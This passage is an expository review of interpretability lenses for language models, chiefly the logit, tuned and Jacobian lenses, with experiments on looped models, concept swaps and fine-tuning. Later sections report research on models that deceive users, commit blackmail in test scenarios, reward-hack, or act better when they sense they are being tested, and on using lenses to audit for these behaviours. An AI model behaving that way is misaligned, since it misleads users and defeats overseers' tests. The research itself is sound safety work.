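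These interventions show that a few late heads can move the output away from Latin letters. This fits the hypothesis that the model uses Latin script by default and switches when necessary. But the interventions are evidence about what controls the script, and a model could have such heads without first spelling the word in Latin letters.

### Two lenses on the same hidden states

Arithmetic offers a stricter test than translation, because the intermediate result is known. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should reach 6 before 7. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same four layers repeatedly before answering. Two layers come before this loop and two more, called the coda, come after it, so with 16 passes the hidden state goes through 68 layers.

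The team read the states with the ordinary logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs a state through the two coda layers before applying the final step. This extends nostalgebraist's earlier variant, which kept a model's last layer in the decoder. On 100 arithmetic questions, the two lenses gave nearly opposite results. The table shows some of the top tokens.

| Hidden state | Logit lens | Coda lens |
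|---|---|---|
| After the first layer of the loop | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the fourth layer of the loop | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

After the fourth layer, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens could begin a number, compared with almost none of the logit lens's. A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that this state contained no arithmetic. One reason for the difference is probably that the coda normally receives output only from the fourth layer of the loop. Training can therefore fit the coda and the fourth layer to each other, but it does not prepare the coda for states from the first layer.

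To look for intermediate results, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and that had different single digits as their intermediate and final results. They read each state with the lens that suited its layer. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate digit should rise in rank before the final one. Both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final digit generally ranked higher. In most examples, though, their order reversed at around the sixth pass, and the team doesn't explain why.

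The comparison has little power to detect steps. Both readouts already favoured digits, so any single digit would rank fairly high. The team's baseline was the word "the", which can't show whether 6 ranked higher than an irrelevant digit such as 4. Huginn also answered only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions correctly, so there may have been no reliable method to detect.

Its performance on longer problems is consistent with the readouts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, and further passes brought no improvement. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the loop, but say their tools could have missed it.

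### Readouts confirmed by interventions

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found clear intermediate steps in much smaller looped models, with three shared layers and hidden states of 256 numbers. The input for their main task named a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, much like asking for the employer of someone's sister. The relations were random, and training rewarded only the final answer. The training inputs had at most 12 tokens, enough for 11 relations.

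The team studied two designs. The first adds the original input again on every pass and reads the answer at a marker after the last relation. With the logit lens, the top token at that marker was the correct intermediate entity after every pass, even on 15-token inputs. That entity was rarely the top token at the positions of the relations.

A correct readout could still have been a by-product, so Liang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the hidden state at the marker. They replaced it with one from another example, and the model applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. For instance, if the marker decodes to "Anna" and the next relation is "employer", replacing the state with one that decodes to "Ben" makes the next readout Ben's employer. This shows that the state behind the readable entity takes part in the next step.

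The second design takes in the input only once and moves the computation along the sequence. The entity reached after each relation became readable at that relation's position, with peak probabilities of 0.95 to 1.00 within the training range and 0.90 to 0.92 just beyond it. When the team changed the state at the fifth position in 64 longer examples, the readout at the sixth position changed to match in 90.6% of them, and the final answer in 73.4%. When they changed the state at position 12, beyond the training range, the next entity matched in 56.3% of examples.

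Knowing which relation a position stands for doesn't reveal whether the model's next pass will apply it. In the first design, the hidden state of each relation changed after the model applied that relation. When the team inserted this "consumed" version too early, the model skipped the relation, and the accuracy of that step fell to 9.4% at position 14. Adding back the average difference between the unused and consumed versions restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The input token was the same throughout.

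These small models may be unusually easy to decode. In the first design, training includes short problems that end after a few passes, so the final step has to read the marker's state at several depths. An ordinary language model has no such requirement for its middle layers. On tasks with exploitable structure, the looped models could reach the right answer without consistently representing each intermediate state.

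### Function vectors with no readable answer

A function vector changes which task a model performs, so it is useful for testing whether the logit lens can detect an influence on the output. Nadaf's study, covered earlier, tried 12 tasks on six models, including naming capitals, forming plurals and giving a word's first letter. Nadaf counted steering with the vector as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the correct token in the top ten for more than 10% of the examples.

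| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The lens succeeded in most cases where steering worked, and the paper's title, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, refers to the ten exceptions. The largest gap was in Llama 3.1 Instruct, where steering produced the right first letter 96% of the time but the lens ranked that letter in the top ten for only 4.7% of examples.

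But the lens readings in this table come from prompts without the function vector. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the right capital on only 8% of those prompts, so there was little reason to expect it in the middle layers. Nadaf also decoded the hidden states after adding the vector. In the base Llama model, the right capital was still in the top ten for at most 7.8% of the examples. In Mistral Instruct, on the task of naming an object's colour, the share of examples with the right answer in the top ten rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

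The low figures for Llama are partly due to the scoring. A steered reply counted as correct if it contained the answer anywhere in its first few tokens, whereas the lens had to rank one particular token highly at the first step. A reply that begins with a different word, or with the same word spaced differently, can pass the first test and fail the second. For first letters, the reply only had to contain the letter. Even without steering, Llama 3.1 Instruct's replies passed this test 27% of the time, while the lens reached at most 4.7% at its best layer. At the last layer, the lens returns the model's actual output, so a failure there can't be due to information hidden in the middle layers.

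Nadaf's results for the vectors themselves are more convincing. He multiplied each function vector by the unembedding matrix and examined the top 50 tokens. Even where a vector gave more than 90% accuracy, the list contained fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of the tokens were correct outputs for any example of the task. The vector for capitals has to work for every country in the test, so it can't contain one particular capital, but it didn't favour capitals as a group either. The vector for first letters was a partial exception, since about 82% of its tokens on the base Llama model were single characters.

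The vectors often worked best when Nadaf added them in the early layers, which left many later layers to carry out the task. Like the earlier toy coordinate with zero weight in every class vector, such a vector could determine the answer without changing any token's score at the layer where he added it. A search for suspicious words at that layer would therefore miss it, even if it completely changed the model's behaviour.

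### Presence and absence as evidence

A readable word shows that the hidden state lines up better with that word's class vector than with others. The word is stronger evidence of a particular concept if it is specific to the prompt and doesn't appear for unrelated prompts. It is evidence of a step in the computation only if changing the state changes the answer to match, as it did in the looped models. A test of this kind did not show that effect for the numbers read from LLaVA's background patches.

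How much a missing word reveals depends on how often the lens would have found it. Suppose a concept is present in half of all cases, and a lens detects it in 50% of the cases where it is present and in 5% of those where it is absent. If the word appears, the probability that the concept is present rises from 50% to 91%:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.91

If the word doesn't appear, the probability falls only to 34%. With a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to 5%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate from cases where an intervention has already confirmed the concept, but it may differ between layers, as it did in Huginn. The Jacobian lens is meant to recover more of the intermediate concepts, which would also make a missing word more informative.

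## The Jacobian lens, 2026

The tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow a hidden state, so it can rank an answer first before the model has computed it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead measured how the final hidden states respond when an earlier one changes slightly, and used the average response as the map from that layer to the output. The Jacobian lens is meant to pick out words that the model is in a position to output, whether or not it ever does.

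### From slopes to a readout

A Jacobian is the table of slopes for a function with several inputs and outputs. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit of a very small change in input j. In the toy model whose later layers make a quarter turn, (x, y) becomes (y, −x). The first output rises one for one with y, and the second falls one for one with x, so the Jacobian is

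J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

A tuned lens would learn the same matrix from examples. Here it comes from the later layers themselves, with no training.

With one such matrix J_l for each layer, the readout is

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that any change to a middle state reaches the last layer unaltered. This is partly true because the residual stream adds the later updates to h_l, so the Jacobian of the final state with respect to h_l is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of those updates.

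Each row of the product W_U · J_l is one token's lens vector at layer l. In the toy model, the lens vector for Paris is (0, 2). Its dot product with the early state (−0.5, 1.5) is 3, which matches Paris's final logit.

Unlike the tuned lens, this formula has no constant term. Suppose the later layers of another toy model only add (2, 2) to every state. Adding a constant doesn't change the slopes, so J_l is the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens misreads the states exactly as the logit lens does. A tuned lens would learn the (2, 2) offset.

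### Averaging over prompts and positions

In a real model the slopes differ from prompt to prompt, and a hidden state also affects later positions through attention. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

The fraction stands for the Jacobian of the final state at position t′ with respect to the layer-l state at position t.

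Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language model interpretability, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves the sport at "Jordan", where "basketball" is an unlikely next word. A change to the hidden state at "Jordan" can still make "basketball" more likely a few positions later, and the average includes that effect.

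On a single prompt, the slopes mix a general tendency to say a word with how the model is using the concept in that prompt. In a question about the number of legs on a spider, for example, a change along the direction for "spider" might mainly affect the logit of "8". Averaging over unrelated prompts should cancel such effects and keep what the prompts have in common.

The average can also be wrong for every case that goes into it. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h and the later layers compute f(h) = h². The slope is 2h, which is 2 at h = 1 and 6 at h = 3, so the average is 4, which matches neither. If the lens multiplied the two states by 4, it would return 4 and 12, but the model computes 1 and 9. At h = −1 and h = 1, the slopes are −2 and 2, so their average is zero even though changing h affects the output in both cases. The lens can therefore work only to the extent that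 slopes agree across prompts.

Nanda contrasts this with linear regression, which predicts the final state from the current one. Regression picks up associations that the later layers have yet to compute. A very small change along a direction is unlikely to set off that extra processing, so the slopes should stay closer to what the state already contains.

### The recipe and its variants

The standard recipe uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. Each sequence requires one forward pass, then one backward pass for each coordinate of the final state. Each backward pass produces one row of every layer's Jacobian.

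Fitting the Jacobian lens takes far less text than fitting the tuned lens, 128,000 tokens instead of about 65 million, but it requires many passes over that text. For a model with hidden states of 1,600 numbers, it would take 1.6 million backward passes, which can run in batches. Once the lens is fitted, reading a hidden state takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several changes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used for most experiments:

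- They measured the effect on the second-last layer instead of the last. This became their default for Sonnet, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.
- They held the attention patterns fixed, so that a change in the state could alter what attention moved but not where it looked.
- They counted only the effect on the same position, or only the effect on later ones.
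- They took the median of the slopes across prompts instead of the mean.

The versions gave fairly similar results, though using the mean and the second-last layer recovered slightly more concepts, and holding attention fixed could make interventions more effective. The choice of positions seems to matter more than these results suggest. Nanda points out that the versions limited to one position only slightly outperformed the logit lens on the paper's tests, so most of the advantage comes from including later positions.

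On Sonnet, a Jacobian lens computed from only ten text sequences beat the logit and tuned lenses at recovering intermediate concepts. Using more sequences improved it only modestly.

### Three lenses on known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poems, and text with typos. For each prompt they knew a concept that the model should work out on the way, and which was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. All the concepts were single tokens. At one chosen position per prompt, they computed

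recovery at k = (concepts in the top k at any layer) / (all concepts tested)

They combined the results for many values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

On one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens's top token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through the layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it returned fragments such as "vah" before about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" lower on its list if it appeared at all.

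The table summarises the comparison.

| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering intermediate concepts | Best on all six sets | Second | Worst |
| Change in output after removing the concept's vector, two-step questions | About twice the others | Lower | Lower |
| Answer changes to match a swapped concept | Most often | Less often | Less often |
| Agreement with the model's next-token distribution | Worst at most layers | Between the two | Best |

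The Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at recovering concepts from two-step questions and associations, but much better on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing from the associations and poems. In those two sets, the chosen position held a full stop or a line break, and the token that follows is a poor clue to the content.

In the first third of Sonnet's layers, the tuned lens's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, yet the two readouts were very different. The difference almost disappeared when the team removed the learned constant b_l. The matrix A_l was therefore close to the identity, and the tuned lens's better predictions came from a constant that is the same for every prompt. This supports the alternative explanation of the common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found in tuned-lens readouts of early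 layers, although they studied other models.

Each test favours one of the methods. The tuned lens is trained for next-token agreement. The recovery test puts it at a disadvantage, because the test uses only concepts that differ from the model's output, and a lens that predicts the output well fills its top ranks with words that count as wrong. The test also accepts a match at any layer, which helps a lens whose top tokens change with depth more than one that returns the same answer throughout. Interventions favour the Jacobian lens, because its vectors come from the average effect of a change on the output. The swaps are still demanding, because the new answer has to follow from the new concept, not just repeat it.

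These results make the tuned lens a poor choice for finding intermediate concepts, at least in Claude, but no worse for studying when the output becomes predictable. The logit lens is better suited to finding those concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in the later layers, and they describe it as very useful in practice.

### The J-space

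A model has more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors can usually combine to produce any hidden state, and in many different ways. A more informative question is how much of a state a few of them can explain. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each state by

h ≈ sum of c_i · v_i, with no negative c_i and at most k tokens

where v_i is the lens vector of token i and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. The point in it closest to h is the state's J-space component, and the rest is the remainder.

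At the last layer of the original toy model, the lens vectors are the class vectors. If k is 1, the best approximation to the final state (1.5, 0.5) is 0.75 times the vector for Paris, or (1.5, 0). This J-space component accounts for 90% of the state's squared length and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5). If k is 2, several sums equal the state exactly, including half of Paris plus half of Rome, and three quarters of Paris plus a quarter of "the". A list of active concepts therefore depends on the search method as well as on the state.

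In Sonnet, the J-space explains much less. In the median case, adding lens vectors improved the approximation more than adding random vectors only up to about 25 tokens, and the lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors could. Many of these tokens name aspects of the same thing, so they don't represent 25 separate thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who wrote one of the invited reviews, cite a further analysis that found only one or two coherent ideas at a time in each layer.

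In the first third of the network, the J-space contained almost nothing recognisable. Readable content appeared at about 38% of the depth, and the next token replaced it at about 92%. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers lack such content or the average slopes fail to read it across so many layers. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness describes in the brain, but take no position on subjective experience.

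### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these directions, the team swapped one concept for another. They wrote the part of the hidden state that lies along the two lens vectors as a · v_1 + b · v_2, and replaced it with b · v_1 + a · v_2. In the toy model's final state, a is 0.75 (for Paris) and b is 0.25 (for "the"). Swapping them changes the state to (0.5, 1.5), which ranks "the" first. A real hidden state has thousands of other dimensions, and the swap leaves those unchanged.

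One experiment prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Another asked it questions with an unstated step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In this example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The team also built a vector for each concept without using the lens. For the naming experiment, they took the model's hidden state after a request to talk about the concept and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space component, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They did the same for the two-step questions, where the J-space component accounted for about 10–15%. The table shows how often each swap succeeded.

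| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: matching answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder apparently works by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space, since blocking that route removed most of the remainder's effect (last row).

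The naming results are less surprising than they look, because lens vectors are defined by their average effect on the model's output, and the experiment has the model output a word. The team also rescaled every change in this experiment to the same length. Before rescaling, a component with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the test compares the effects of the two directions at equal strength, not at their normal sizes. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never outputs the swapped concept.

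One objection is that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, "8". The team tested this by swapping vectors at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only because its vector contained some of the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

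Success varied by model and concept. On a set of 50 two-step questions, the swap put the expected answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A larger test applied 16 questions to the same concepts, such as asking for the capital, language and continent of France after replacing France with China. The correct new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector, so the model may have represented it in another direction.

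### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Two experiments on Sonnet show how much a readout can differ from what the model is using. In the first, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language. The swap also changed its choice of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text, so those two tasks didn't depend on the word in the readout.

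The second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To break a line in the right place, the model has to keep track of the line's length. It did so, but no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one of the passages, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

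These experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the differences between tasks were large, so a missing word is weak evidence even where the lens is known to work.

Removing J-space content in general had similar effects. The team removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

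### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. In a test scenario involving blackmail, the readout contained the fragments "black" and "ext". A reader has to guess that these belong to longer words, and some concepts may not even produce a recognisable fragment.

The template lens is one attempt to remove this limit. Gurnee and colleagues chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. They recorded the model's hidden states at the end of the passages and computed a vector for each word w:

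t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state before the word w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. The small term λI keeps the inversion stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot in every context. If two independent coordinates have variances 4 and 1, and the average state before a word differs from the overall average by (2, 1), its template points along (0.5, 1).

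A result called Stein's lemma connects this to the Jacobian lens. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and g(h) is the probability that the next word is w, then

average slope of g = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(h) · (h − μ)

Weighting the states by the probability of w makes the right-hand side proportional to Σ⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ), which is the template without its stabilising term. The left-hand side is close to what a Jacobian lens would compute for w. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the word's probability depends on more than one of them, so the lemma suggests that the results will be similar but doesn't prove it.

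The team tested both lenses on 126 questions, each involving an unstated concept one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the concept got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Swapping the templates of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens of their names did not produce this change.

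The template lens otherwise resembles the tuned lens, since it also learns which states precede an output. It sometimes gives the answer in early layers. A few words appear near the top of its rankings in many unrelated texts, and the team removed them from the list. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and the words must be chosen in advance.

A third method, the oracle lens, trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into template vectors, so researchers don't have to choose the words. On a line of faulty code, it returned "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug better than any single token could. The method requires much more compute. Together, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after the same rescaling by Σ.

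### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia computed a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 sequences. They had to write new prompts to suit the model. They compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and with the effect of reading or swapping the final answer itself.

The multilingual and typo results replicated. Associations scored poorly, but Nanda counts them as a success because relevant words ranked well above others and the data allowed only one correct word per prompt. The arithmetic and poetry replications failed. He thinks this could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

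On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. One explanation is that Qwen represents Paris roughly as France plus a general direction for capitals. Swapping France for China would then push the output from Paris towards Beijing even if the model never used France as a step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and included many such pairs. In Claude, the two kinds of swap work at different depths, which counts against this explanation. The strongest evidence for intermediate steps therefore currently comes from models whose weights outsiders can't examine.

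The group also noticed Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does this mean" at the ends of ambiguous sentences. Steering Qwen away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The test used six prompts chosen because the tokens were prominent in them. Removing the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect.

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. The blogger who had measured the logit lens's ranks on GPT-2 small also computed a Jacobian lens for that model, at first from only 30 sequences. On 60 test prompts, it ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers, with median ranks in the thousands in the early layers. On GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were nearly equal at the remaining layer, with a rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit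 lens.

The small fitting set is probably not the main cause of the poor early ranks. Refitting on 150 sequences changed little, and ten sequences were enough for Sonnet. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence, where hidden-state vectors can be unusually long, improved the average early rank from 8,320 to 408, but this was still far worse than the logit lens.

The choice of test explains more, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain this way why the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, since its average includes later positions. The experiment shows that the method isn't a general improvement on the logit lens for small models. It doesn't contradict the main claim about Claude, because the blogger did not test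 intermediate concepts.

### Where the average breaks down

Looped models, which run the same layers several times, show what happens when slopes are no longer similar across prompts. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer and computed lenses from 1,000 sequences. They studied Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which earlier researchers had read with the logit lens and a coda lens. They compared both with an ordinary model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

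A lens aimed at Ouro's final state returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. To find out why, Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. They confirmed separately that the states at both ends of each route represented Italy, then checked whether the average Jacobian between them preserved the concept.

| Route | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity with the actual state | Italy recovered |
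|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to a later layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, second loop to third loop | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The route between Ouro's loops matched the actual state better overall than Qwen's did, but it lost the concept. How well a lens approximates the whole vector therefore doesn't determine whether it preserves a particular word.

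Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which requires a readable prediction at the end of every loop. At that point the model turns its state into something close to an output token, and the next loop converts it back in a way that a single matrix can't capture. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, the lens worked over only about two passes through the repeated layers, so they needed a series of lenses there too.

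The readouts in Ouro were thus empty because the lens failed, not because the early loops did nothing. The lens could also be failing on the first third of Claude's layers, which are likewise the furthest from the final state.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study the effects of training Haiku 4.5 on ethical reflection. They took transcripts of unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it only on answers that discussed ethical principles. They then tested it on tasks without such a question. In one test, an agent had made up a software bug, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. In another, instructions for a professional role contained a hidden order to deceive the user. A second model graded the replies from 0, for open disclosure, to 1, for deception.

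After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the readouts taken before the model had written anything. The team removed the lens vectors of these words, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
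| Order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement without affecting the original model, which is good evidence that the lens found part of what the training changed. The second test is less clear because the original model also became more deceptive, so some of the increase in deception in the trained model may be a general effect of suppressing words about honesty.

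### Auditing and unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better because of it, even if it never mentions the test. In a scenario where the model could commit blackmail, the Jacobian lens returned words such as "leverage", and also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues report that removing representations like those of "fake" and "fictional" can bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

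Nanda finds the readouts persuasive but finds the removal harder to interpret. Suppressing a word's vector also makes the model less likely to write that word, and a text may continue differently without a remark about being tested. Simply banning the word from the output might cause a similar change. If the lens indicated that a model had recognised a test, he would moderately raise his estimate that it had.

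Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda's review, the agent did moderately better with it than with sparse autoencoders. In some settings, it did about as well as with natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe hidden states in sentences and take more resources to build. With the lens, the agent did much worse at detecting reward hacking and unexpected switches of language. Nanda is unsure of the labels used to score the comparison, so the ranking is tentative.

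A simpler baseline can perform almost as well as the lens. A reader of Nanda's review tried a published lens for Qwen2.5 7B on a model that followed hints without admitting it. On new examples, the lens-based detector scored 0.746 and a detector using only word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin the reader had set in advance. The lens-based detector stayed near chance on control data without hidden behaviour, which is some reassurance about false alarms.

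Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. The lens showed no number when the model was keeping count of characters, and if training had made a harmful habit equally automatic, the lens might show no word for it either.

### Measuring uncertainty

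The lens vectors can also be building blocks for other measures. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used them to track doubt in models that write out their reasoning. They distinguished four kinds: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they averaged the lens vectors of words that express it and subtracted the average for words that express the corresponding certainty:

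direction = average vector of doubtful words − average vector of certain words

They rescaled the vectors to equal length before averaging them, then made the four directions perpendicular to one another. Comparing each token's hidden state with these directions shows where in the reasoning a given kind of doubt appears. The method needs no labels for right and wrong answers.

The method scores a whole answer by measuring how strongly the state at the end of the reasoning points towards doubt, then multiplying this by the average entropy of the model's predictions along the way. Braun and colleagues report that the score beat established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, including when they controlled for the length of the reasoning, since wrong answers tend to be longer. Because the score also depends on entropy, its accuracy alone doesn't show how much the lens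 vectors contribute. Their interventions provide more direct evidence, since changing hidden states along the four directions could make a model hesitate even over simple questions.
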